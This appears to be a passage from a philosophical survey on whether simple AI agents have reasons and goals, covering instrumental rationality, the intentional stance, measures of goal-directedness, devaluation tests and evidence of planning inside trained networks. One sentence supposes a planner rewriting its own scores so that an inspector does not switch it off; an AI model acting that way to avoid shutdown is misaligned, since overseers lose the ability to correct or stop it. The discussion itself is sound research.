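If Korsgaard is right that the rule about means binds only agents who have some end worth holding, the robot whose owner typed 5 for a box of dust has no reason to make its three moves. It still makes them, because its program picks the plan with the highest score.

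Even if the minimal agent has no reason to take the means, it may still take them. People who decide that a project is pointless often lose interest in it, so it is easy to confuse having no reason to act with not acting. But the robot forms no opinion about whether a box is worth opening, and nothing in its program would reduce a score if it did. Given Korsgaard's distinction between recommending and predicting, we can't infer that the robot ought to go right from the fact that it always does, or that it will stay put from the fact that it has no reason to move.

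Korsgaard's claim that there is no agent without a will doesn't change the forecast either. If she is right, the robot's journey is an event and not an action, but the box still opens. Her view does help predict what the robot will *fail* to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, a person who intends an end but not the means can resolve the conflict in three ways: intend the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means are necessary. The robot can take the means or revise its forecasts, but it can't drop the end.

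### Doubts about a separate rule for means

Some philosophers agree with Korsgaard that reasons come from worthwhile ends, and conclude that we don't need a special rule about means. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, points out that a would-be murderer can't create a reason to poison somebody by making the death his goal. We can also have a reason to do something that isn't among our ends. If Annabel cares only about her career, she still has a reason to feed her two-year-old, and so a reason to buy food. Raz's *facilitative principle* covers such cases: when we have a good enough reason to do something, we have a reason to follow one of the plans that would let us do it.

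If the left box in the corridor held medicine that somebody needed, this principle would give a bystander a reason to open it, regardless of the scores the owner had typed. The robot can predict that opening the box would release the medicine, but it can't treat this as a reason to change direction.

Raz acknowledges the difficulty that someone who bungles the means to a worthless end seems to go wrong in the same way as someone who bungles a worthy project. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, builds an account around this. People can be very skilful in pursuing ends that they themselves think bad, which Wallace calls *cleverness*. A teacher may choose to go to the beach on the first warm day of term without believing that the fun is any reason to skip a class, but having chosen to go, the teacher would be muddled not to pack a towel.

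Wallace thinks the rule about means applies only to ends that someone has chosen, even if that person doesn't approve of them. He treats choice as a commitment distinct both from wanting something and from judging it good. He explains the teacher's confusion as a conflict between beliefs. To intend a trip to the beach, the teacher must believe that the trip is possible. If the teacher also believes that the trip requires intending to leave the house, and knows that they don't intend to, these beliefs can't all be true. On this account, failing to take the means is partly a failure of prediction, which an excellent predictor would notice. But noticing the conflict doesn't settle whether to leave the house or give up the trip.

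Sylvan, in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, doubts that much everyday reasoning is about means. Suppose I want to respect your privacy, so I knock before entering your room. Knocking is what respecting your privacy amounts to on this occasion, rather than a means of producing a state of affairs in which your privacy is respected. The difference can affect behaviour. Somebody who wanted to maximise respect for privacy in the world might read one person's diary to stop five other people from reading diaries, while somebody who simply respected privacy wouldn't.

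A planner can imitate either person. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions score whole histories, including the agent's own actions, so a designer could set a large penalty for each diary the agent itself reads. The agent would then behave as if it respected privacy. Sylvan could reply that the model describes the agent's behaviour correctly but not its thinking, because the agent would be avoiding a low score rather than acting for the sake of anyone's privacy.

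### Taking a stand and settling a question

Harry Frankfurt proposed a different test in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People desire things such as food and drugs, and they also have desires about which of those desires should move them. Frankfurt described two drug addicts. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay clean, so he feels defeated when he takes the drug. The other may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt called the second addict a *wanton*, and thought all non-human animals and very young children are wantons too.

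Frankfurt allowed that a wanton may be highly intelligent and may deliberate about how to get what he wants. Such a wanton closely resembles an agent with only prediction, means-ends reasoning and some desires. The corridor robot with scores is at best a wanton, since it has a ranking of boxes but no view about whether that ranking should guide it.

A designer could add a second scoring that ranks the possible scorings of boxes. The robot might then prefer to be a robot that goes left, and rewrite its own numbers. But Gary Watson objected that a person could be a wanton about these higher desires too. If a desire has no authority merely because somebody has it, a desire one level up seems to have no more. Korsgaard would agree that what is missing is a judgement about reasons, not another layer of desire. On her view, a person steps back from a desire and asks whether to act on it. Pendlebury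 (2025) reports that several recent critics dislike this view because it makes our desires look like alien impulses, unconnected to our own thinking.

On the simple Humean model, people weigh their desires and beliefs and act on the result. Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that people also form intentions, which are commitments that settle a question and hold unless something gives them reason to reconsider. For example, someone who decides on Monday to take Thursday's train stops comparing trains with buses, starts looking for a hotel, and turns down lunch at home on Thursday. People need such plans because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with others and with their own future selves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers of action now agree that intentions don't reduce to beliefs and desires.

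A variation on the corridor shows how a robot without intentions can keep changing direction. Both boxes score 5, moves don't reduce the score and there is no time limit. Before every move, the robot works out the best plans again and tosses a coin if they tie. If it moves from cell 2 to cell 3, for example, both boxes still score 5, so it tosses the coin again and may turn back. With boxes in cells 0 and N, a robot that starts in cell k takes k × (N − k) moves on average to reach a box.

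| Corridor | Start | Robot that settles on one box | Robot that tosses a coin before every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells 0 to 4 | Cell 2 | 2 moves | 4 moves on average |
| Cells 0 to 100 | Cell 50 | 50 moves | 2,500 moves on average |

Every move is the first step of a best plan, so the robot's means-ends reasoning is faultless, but it lacks a decision that lasts from one move to the next. Breaking ties alphabetically would fix this case. So would a small penalty for each move, because the nearer box would be the better choice after one toss. A more general remedy is to store the chosen plan and reconsider it only when the forecasts change. Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack sketched a computer architecture along these lines in 1988. Engineers can therefore supply much of what the robot lacks by Bratman's standard without enabling it to judge whether a box is worth opening.

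### Reasoning about ends

Aristotle wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Aurel Kolnai's *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) took the opposite view. As Sylvan explains, Kolnai thought that finding means is ordinary factual reasoning and that only reasoning about ends is truly practical. David Wiggins, in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), argued that people often begin with an end too vague to act on. Someone who wants a good holiday can't look up the means to one until they have worked out what a good holiday would be for them.

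Sylvan gives a smaller example, adapted from Henry Richardson. A diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that the only such dish is a salad, and thinks it would be very nice. The diner then wants the salad for its own sake. The salad isn't a means to eating something light and vegetarian, because it is itself light and vegetarian.

Suppose the robot's owner deletes the scores and tells it to open "a good box". The robot can find a route to either box, but the instruction doesn't specify which to open. The robot could predict which box its owner would call good and open that one. This is close to a proposal by Stuart Russell, whom Wright and Sparks discuss in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (2023). Russell wants machines to remain uncertain about what people want and to keep trying to find out. Such a machine can use prediction to make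 a vague end specific, but only because it already has the fixed end of doing what people want.

This doesn't work so well for an agent's own ends. If I haven't decided what a good holiday would be, I can try to forecast what I will decide, but I still have to decide. I could instead forecast which holiday I would enjoy most, but then I have already taken enjoyment as my standard. So an agent with only prediction and means-ends reasoning can make an end more specific if it has a standard for comparing the candidates. Otherwise, it has to pick one without a standard.

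Agents can also acquire ends because having them is useful. David Schmidtz, in *Choosing Ends* (1994), notes that people sometimes want to have something to care about. A bored retiree might take up birdwatching for this reason and come to love birds for their own sake. Schmidtz calls the aim of finding something to care about *maieutic*, from the Greek word for midwifery, because a person achieves it by giving birth to other ends. Hubin describes the reverse case, in which giving up an end is useful. Amelia can't stop spending time on a hopeless attempt to improve her relationship with her mother, and she may do better by her other ends if she stops caring about improving it.

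An agent can use means-ends reasoning to change even its final goals, but it always judges the change by goals it already has. The retired woman wanted to escape boredom, and Amelia had other ends to protect. A robot with no scores would have no goals by which to judge such a change. A perfect planner would have less use for these changes than people do. Amelia gains by dropping her end because she can't help acting on it, while a perfect planner would stop spending time on a box it couldn't reach. It would gain from rewriting its scores mainly if the scores had effects of their own, for example if an inspector switched off any robot that ranked the right box first.

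Wright and Sparks think that means-ends reasoning is not enough. People sometimes want bad or pointless things, so they would like machines to assess for themselves which ends are good. They also hold that a machine that pursues pointless ends efficiently isn't really intelligent. This claim is related to Müller and Cannon's dispute with the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström over Bostrom's thesis. It conflicts with the minimal definitions of "intelligent" but doesn't refute them. The view is more interesting as a proposal for engineers, though somebody would still have to specify how the machine should recognise a good end and why recognising one would lead it to act.

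### Acting for reasons in a modest sense

Agency may come in degrees, so the robot could fall short of Korsgaard's standard and still be a simpler kind of agent. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) looks for the most basic difference between agents and non-agents by comparing two ways of training a machine. In *supervised learning*, a system learns to give the right output for each input, such as the right label for each photograph. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error which outputs lead to reward. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency on an earlier account by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Butlin thinks only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because their training is sensitive to the consequences of their outputs.

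For example, a simple habit learner in the corridor keeps an estimate of the reward for each move in each cell, and all the estimates start at 0. The right box gives a reward of 5 and the left box gives a reward of 1. Suppose that, while trying moves at random, the learner goes straight to the right box on three runs.

| After run | Going right in cell 1 | Going right in cell 2 | Going right in cell 3 |
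|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

On the first run, only the move into cell 4 brings a reward. On the second, going right in cell 2 leads to a cell where the expected reward is 5, so the learner raises its estimate for that move too. On the third, it does the same for going right in cell 1. That move never brings a reward directly, but the learner comes to favour it over the left box because of where it leads. A system that labels photographs normally has nothing like this to learn, since its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

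Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that such learners meet plausible conditions for *minimal agency*, and that those which also search ahead with a model of their surroundings can reasonably be said to act for reasons. The habit learner's table contains only numbers for moves, so nothing in it represents the box. A planner chooses three moves to the right because it forecasts that they will open the right box. That forecast is the planner's reason for going right, in the sense that it explains the choice by what the choice would achieve.

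Butlin uses "reason" in a modest sense. Raz distinguishes reasons that explain something, such as the reason for a storm, from reasons that count in favour of doing something. Butlin's planner has a reason that explains its choice, and unlike the reason for a storm, this one involves the planner's own forecast of the result. That doesn't settle whether anything counts in favour of opening the box. Korsgaard and Raz can accept that a planner that goes to a box of dust acts for a reason in Butlin's sense, while denying that it has any good reason to go.

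## How to tell whether behaviour is directed at a goal

We need to know how a planner works before we can say that it goes right because it forecasts that the right-hand box will open. People rarely know this about the agents around them, yet they talk confidently about what those agents want. Interpretationists think this confidence is reasonable because, in their view, whether an agent has a goal depends on how we can best describe its behaviour.

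Dennett's *True Believers* compares two views of belief. Realists think having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, an internal fact about a person that an observer can often make a good guess at. Interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent, which people don't expect a scan to show. The same choice arises for desires and goals.

### Feedback

An early attempt to define purpose by behaviour came from engineering. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the project was not a success, but that it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of *negative feedback*. A system with negative feedback acts to reduce the gap between the present state and a target.

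In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying any object through its inputs and outputs, leaving aside its inner structure. According to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, they concluded that negative feedback controls purposeful behaviour. A thermostat is the standard example because it keeps the heater running until the room reaches the set temperature, which takes longer if somebody opens a window.

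We can detect feedback in the corridor by pushing the robot. Suppose one robot plays back a recording of three moves to the right, while another moves right whenever it senses that it is not in cell 4. Both open the right box if nobody interferes. If somebody pushes each robot back from cell 2 to cell 1 after its first move, the robot with the recording stops in cell 3, while the other makes an extra move and opens the box.

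Rosenblueth and colleagues treated predictive behaviour as a more refined kind of purposeful behaviour. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where it predicts the mouse will be, not where the mouse is now. On this account, a thermostat has a purpose although it predicts nothing, while a program that only forecasts the weather has no purpose because it does not act to bring anything closer to a goal.

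Feedback seems too common to show that behaviour is directed at a goal. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the lowest point however we push it, but few people would say that it wants to be there. Excluding the marble because it has no sensor and sends no signals would rely on facts about inner structure, which the method was supposed to leave out.

### The intentional stance

Dennett asked instead which kind of description helps us predict a system. Using the *physical stance*, we predict it from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Using the *design stance*, we assume it works as its maker intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Using the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want, and expect it to do whatever would satisfy those wants if the beliefs were true. Nobody could predict a chess program's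 next move from the electrons in its chips, but anyone who assumes it wants to win can rule out most legal moves.

Dennett still thought that goals were real. He imagined a Martian who could predict human affairs particle by particle. The Martian watches a woman on the telephone with her husband, who is bringing his boss home to dinner, and hears her ask him to buy wine. A human observer predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, after an immense calculation, but doesn't understand how the human did it with so little calculation. If the husband had found one road closed, he would have taken another, and the human's prediction would still have come true. Dennett thought the Martian was missing a real pattern that we can see only if we think in terms of beliefs and desires.

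The thermostat is a borderline case because, as Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) explain in *Agents and Devices*, two descriptions of it are about equally simple: "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting". For a falling stone, the physical description is clearly better, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a curve. For the main network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, the goal-based description is clearly better. Even without searching ahead, this network can play at a high level by reacting to the position on the board. "It wants to win" is a very short description of the network, whereas a mechanical one would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

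*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter standard, the *unity condition*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. No single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and only these, but saying that the animal wants food unites them. A thermostat fails the condition because one mechanism explains everything it does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing to the explanation. The condition is close to James's test, which also required one end and varied means.

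### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They define a *device* as something that we describe by listing how it responds to its inputs, and an *agent* as something that we describe by what it is trying to achieve. An observer begins by thinking the two equally likely, then works out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each description:

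P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

For example, suppose we see the corridor robot move right three times. If it is an agent, we think it is equally likely to want either of the two boxes and takes the shortest route, so the probability of this behaviour is 1/2. If it is a device, we think it has a fixed move for each of the three middle cells. Only one of the 27 possible combinations gives three moves to the right, so the probability is 1/27. The formula then gives a 93 per cent chance that the robot is an agent.

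But suppose we consider only devices that repeat a single move for ever. There are three of these, so the behaviour has a probability of 1/3 under the device description, and the chance that the robot is an agent falls to 60 per cent, even though its behaviour is the same in both calculations. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call their result a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge.

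They tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices reacted only to their last move and whatever was in front of them, which still allowed about 10^14 different lookup tables. The possible agents each wanted one balloon and planned a route to it, with some rate of mistakes. The table gives the surprise of each path under each description (−ln p, as in active inference). The description with the lower number predicts the path better.

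| Path of the triangle | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
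| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92 per cent probability |

The clumsy journey to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal than the efficient trip to the magenta one. The odds in favour of an agent are almost 100,000 to one for the blue balloon and about 940 to one for the magenta. The blue balloon was hard to reach, and a simple device was very unlikely to get there by accident. So an agent can have a clear goal without being especially good at reaching it.

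The triangle that changed direction looked like an agent only because the method allowed agents to change goals occasionally. For an agent that had to keep one goal throughout, the surprise was 92.1, much higher than for a device. How the path along the walls is interpreted also depends on which goals the observer allows. The list included only the four balloons, so it left out avoiding walls, even though that would be a natural way to describe the triangle's goal.

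A longer list wouldn't remove this dependence. Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version that considers every device a computer could run. One of those devices is a general planning program with a goal written into it. The agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the length of that planning program, so no amount of evidence can rule out the device description.

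### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, rate systems on a scale instead of classifying each one as an agent or a device. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a short track, with cheese to its left or right. It can see the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. To measure how far the mouse's behaviour is directed at getting the cheese, we score getting it as +1 and missing it as −1. We consider mice at every level of success, from always missing the cheese to always getting it, and assume that each behaves as randomly as its level of success allows, to avoid extra assumptions. The probability of each choice is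 proportional to e^(β × score), where β represents how reliably the mouse pursues the cheese.

The best prediction for this mouse uses a β of about 0.69. This gives weights of 2 for going towards the cheese and 0.5 for going away, which correspond to probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. The average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse actually does is then −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19.

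A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is just as unlikely to do so by accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Multiplying every utility by ten doesn't change the score, since a smaller β cancels it out.

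Longer tasks allow higher scores because they provide more evidence. If the corridor robot has exactly three moves, with three options for each, it can reach the right box only by going straight there, which scores 3 × ln 3, or about 3.30. If it had extra moves, it could waste some and still succeed, so success would be weaker evidence that it was aiming at the box.

MacDermott and colleagues found much the same in a simulated world with a cliff, where wind sometimes blew the agent towards the edge. They widened the goal from one square to four and, for each version, measured the goal-directedness of an agent that behaved perfectly, using both the true reward and the best scoring rule that a small neural network could find.

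| Size of the goal | Measured against the true reward | Measured against the best scoring found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The first measure mostly fell as the goal became easier, although it rose slightly at the last step. The second hardly changed. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than its real one did. The search can also miss the best scoring, which probably explains why the scoring it found did worse than the true reward when the goal was a single square.

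In another experiment, the agents made some of their moves at random. The score against the true reward was 2.4 when one move in ten was random, 0.20 when half were, and almost zero when nine in ten were.

The measure can't always distinguish a final goal from an instrumental one. The corridor robot can open the right box only by entering cell 4, so "it wants to be in cell 4" predicts its moves at least as well as "it wants to open the box". MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that when a decision can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate step, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards that step as towards the outcome. This is useful in practice because an observer doesn't have to wait years to find evidence of a long-term goal.

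### Any behaviour maximises something

If we count an agent's own moves among its possible goals, every agent that behaves predictably gets the top score for goal-directedness, because its goal could be to make exactly the moves it makes. A suitable reward can make any behaviour optimal, even moving back and forth between two cells forever. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah constructs such a reward for any agent by giving it 1 point at each step if it does what its program would make it do after the history so far, and 0 otherwise, so even a robot that only twitches earns the maximum reward.

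Shah disputes the claim that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's show that a very intelligent machine must pursue goals. He accepts that such a machine should behave as if it maximised some utility function, but the twitching robot also behaves this way. He treats whether people will choose to build machines with goals as a separate question.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* agrees that the argument is technically sound, but replies that a goal has to describe the behaviour more briefly than the mechanism does. "It wants the right box" is a short description that covers every starting cell and any obstacle. The twitching robot's utility function is no shorter than the list of its twitches, so it doesn't help predict them. This is a good reply, but it means that the evidence for a goal comes from the simplicity of the description, not from the fact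 that the robot maximises something.

AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also accepts Shah's observation, but defends a connection between consistent choices and goals. An agent that already cares about some outcomes has a reason to drop habits that waste them, whereas the corridor robot without scores has no such reason because nothing it does is a waste.

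### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that measures of this kind have deeper problems. Suppose the mouse is looking for cheese on a track that has none. A determined search and an aimless walk then do equally well, because neither can find any. Or suppose a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse will fall in whichever way it goes. A mouse whose goal is to reach the black hole would then do no better or worse at it than one that wanders about.

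MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent scores 0 for any outcome it can't affect, but this doesn't settle either case. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that 0 is also the highest score available there, so one can conclude at most that every way of behaving is equally directed at the cheese. The score measures evidence for a goal, though, and MacDermott and colleagues say explicitly that an agent may have a goal even when there is no evidence for it. An experimenter can learn more about whether a mouse likes cheese by putting some on the track than by watching the mouse on an empty one.

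It is harder to tell exactly which goal the mouse has. It might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It might accept cream cheese, or cheese that it can only eat tomorrow. Each experiment rules out some of these possibilities, but a more detailed description of the goal can always fit the same results. A second mouse makes the goal even harder to identify, because an observer has to work out what each mouse thinks about the other. For example, if one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a bad sense of smell.

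Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a network would settle whether its behaviour is directed at a goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They suggest that networks can carry out the same task in so many ways that they share no common trace of the goal. This is evidence against reading goals from those numbers alone, though researchers have had more success studying a network's activity while it runs.

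They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, and that each one reflects only how well a system fits a particular model of it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They divide agency into four conditions and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer.

| Condition | Example of the observer's choice |
|---|---|
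| The agent has a boundary | Whether a stick belongs to the person using it |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which causes to include: a falling wall looks less active once we include the wrecking ball |
| It has a goal | Whether a broken thermostat that always heats to 20°C has the goal of 20°C |
| It adapts | Whether a fixed rule that gives different responses to different inputs counts as adapting |

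Whether we attribute a goal in the corridor example also depends on where we draw the boundary. We can say that the robot has a goal if the scores are in its memory. But if we draw the boundary around its route-finder alone, the scores come from outside, and the route-finder is a tool that somebody else is using.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work. Even if they are right, goals need not be a matter of opinion. A train passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured relative to the seat or the track, but everyone who measures it relative to the track gets the same answer. Likewise, two observers who use the same boundary and the same list of possible goals will calculate the same score for the robot. Observers may disagree about which boundary to use, but if one choice leads to correct predictions about what the robot will do when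 something changes and another does not, they have a reason to prefer the first. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame.

### Changing what the outcome is worth

Watching an agent in its usual surroundings is often not enough to tell whether it has a goal. In the corridor, a robot that read its moves from a table behaved just like a planner until somebody swapped the scores. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives a similar example from noughts and crosses. A program that works out its moves and one that looks them up play identically until somebody changes the rules so that three in a row loses. When we say that something has a goal, we are partly predicting what it will do in new situations like these.

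MacDermott and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Zachary Kenton and others, which defines an agent as a system that adapts when somebody changes how its environment works. This definition would handle new situations better than a measure based on ordinary behaviour. But it only sorts systems into agents and non-agents, and the result can depend on which parts of the situation the observer labels as "mechanisms". *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes tests that use interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with a mechanism that stores goals.

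*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* reports that a standard textbook on reinforcement learning distinguishes goal-directed behaviour, which knowledge of consequences and their value controls, from habits, which suitable stimuli trigger more or less automatically. Because the two can look the same, psychologists have used *outcome devaluation* to tell them apart in animals for decades. They make the outcome of a behaviour worthless to the animal and see whether the behaviour changes at once.

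We can run the test in the corridor by emptying the right box, which used to score 5, and leaving the left box at 1. A planner given this information turns left on its next run, because it predicts that going right will bring nothing. Suppose a habit learner stores one value for each direction and, after each run, halves the error in the value for the direction it took.

| Run after the change | Stored value of right | Stored value of left | Habit learner | Planner |
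|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | Goes right | Goes left |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | Goes right | Goes left |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1 | Goes right | Goes left |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1 | Goes left | Goes left |

The habit learner makes three wasted trips, but by the fourth run both robots go left, and an observer who arrived then would see no difference between them. The useful comparison is the first run, before the habit learner has found the box empty.

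Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) built their experiment around this point in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet, and received another kind whatever they did. The experimenters then made each rat dislike one of the two foods by pairing it with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats feel ill. When the rats could press the lever again, it produced no food, so they couldn't learn anything new about what pressing was worth. The rats that had come to dislike the food they used to earn pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference. The rats seem to have combined their knowledge that the lever brought this food with their knowledge that this food was now nasty.

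More training can remove the effect of devaluation. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the first group, even though both groups refused to eat the pellets. So an animal's action may be directed at a goal at first and become more like a habit with training. This effect of training is less reliable in people. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce it in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018).

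An older experiment made an outcome valuable instead of worthless. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) let rats explore a maze with 14 choice points once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day. The third group made many wrong turns for ten days, but almost as soon as the food appeared, it did about as well as the group that had always had it. These rats had apparently learned where the paths led without having much use for the knowledge, like a corridor robot that can predict where every route leads before anyone gives it a score. The comparison is inexact because a rat in a maze has other motives, such as curiosity or wanting to get out.

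An agent can pass a devaluation test without planning. A third kind of robot could store where each direction usually leads and, separately, what each place is worth. If it is told that the right box is empty, it turns left at once, without working out any steps in advance. Changing the route distinguishes this robot from a planner. If both are told that there is now a wall between cells 2 and 3, the planner recalculates, but this robot keeps its stored note that "right leads to cell 4" until it has walked into the wall. Researchers call this kind of memory a *successor representation*. Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people, too, adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes, which suggests that they rely on this kind of memory to some extent.

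### Planning inside trained networks

A large neural network could learn either to store values, as habit learners do, or to search, as planners do. One reply to *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* points out that several powerful game-playing systems have no built-in model of the world yet still seem fairly goal-directed, and suggests that behaviour varies smoothly from habitual to goal-directed. Researchers have since looked inside some small networks to see what they learned.

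Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck permanently, and planning ahead helps. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play the game by trial and error. They gave it a memory that it could update several times before each move, but no search procedure and no model of the game. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, as we would expect if it were planning.

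In *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network with 1.29 million adjustable numbers. They noticed that it sometimes paced in circles at difficult moments, which gave it more time to compute. They could also predict its future moves from its internal activity and change what it did next by altering that activity.

Thomas Bush and colleagues reported more direct evidence in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They could tell from the network's activity which way it was going to push a box across each square of the puzzle. These predictions formed whole routes, which the network built by working forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the team wrote a different route into the activity, the network tended to follow it. The network began to benefit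 from extra computing time at about the same stage of training as the plans appeared.

These interventions make a strong case that the network plans, because altering its record of future moves alters the moves themselves. That wouldn't happen if the record were a by-product that played no part in choosing them. So trial and error, which can produce a mere habit in a simple learner, can also produce means-ends reasoning in a network whose designers never built it in. But the network's goal may still be inseparable from its skill, because its task was always to push boxes onto targets.

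A network can also learn the wrong goal, or more than one. Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. As with the red box that was always on the right, its behaviour in training could not have revealed that it would do this.

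Among the network's many channels, the team found 11 whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. By adding activity at another position, they could often draw the mouse there without moving the cheese. Their control was only partial. Other parts of the network also carried information about the cheese, and the mouse was still drawn to the top right corner. "It wants the cheese" was therefore a fairly good description of this mouse, partly because of a signal that the researchers could find and move.

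## Whether systems trained only to predict come to pursue goals

The maze-solving mouse learned from rewards for finding cheese, so it is not surprising that it ended up heading for something. Developers of large language models first train a network to predict the next *token* (a word or part of one) in a huge collection of human writing, without rewarding it for what happens afterwards. They then usually train it further, with examples of good answers and with rewards, and the finished model can work on tasks that users give it. If the first stage alone produced a system that pursued goals, a scoring could arise from learning to predict, without anybody supplying one.

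### Why a pure predictor might have no goals

Suppose a story in the training text reads "the robot opened the box and found dust". Given the text up to "found", the network assigns "dust" a probability of 70 per cent and "gold" 30 per cent. Its *log loss* is −ln of the probability it assigned to the actual next word, here −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36. This is the same quantity as surprise in active inference. Training adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss. The network then predicts the following word from the real text rather than its own guess.

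In this kind of training, the text already exists, so the network's forecasts can't change which words come next. Suppose 70 per cent of such stories continue with dust and the rest with gold, and that stories about gold are easier to continue. If the network raised its forecast for gold to 90 per cent, its average loss on that word would rise from 0.61 to 1.64, and the later words would be no easier to predict. The corridor robot has a reason to enter cell 2 because cell 2 is on the way to the right box. None of the network's outputs during training helps bring about a later result in this way, so training doesn't favour networks that take intermediate steps.

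Butlin uses this difference to decide which systems are agents, and concludes that a language model is not one after the first stage of training. People often use such a model by adding each word it produces to the text and running it again, so choosing words for their effect on later ones would help. But the model's outputs never affected its inputs during training, so it had no chance to learn to do this. Even a model that considered which words could follow a candidate word would not be an agent, in Butlin's view, if it did so only to get the next word right.

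Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, reach a similar conclusion by defining a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that labels photographs and reports probabilities as accurately as it can has no such preference, but it gains one if its makers give one label double weight. Suppose a photograph is 40 per cent likely to show a panda and 60 per cent likely to show a badger. Doubling the weight on pandas raises the reported probability of a panda to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57 per cent, so the program now labels the photograph a panda. By the same reasoning, a network that models human writing as it is has no goal until further training favours some answers over others.

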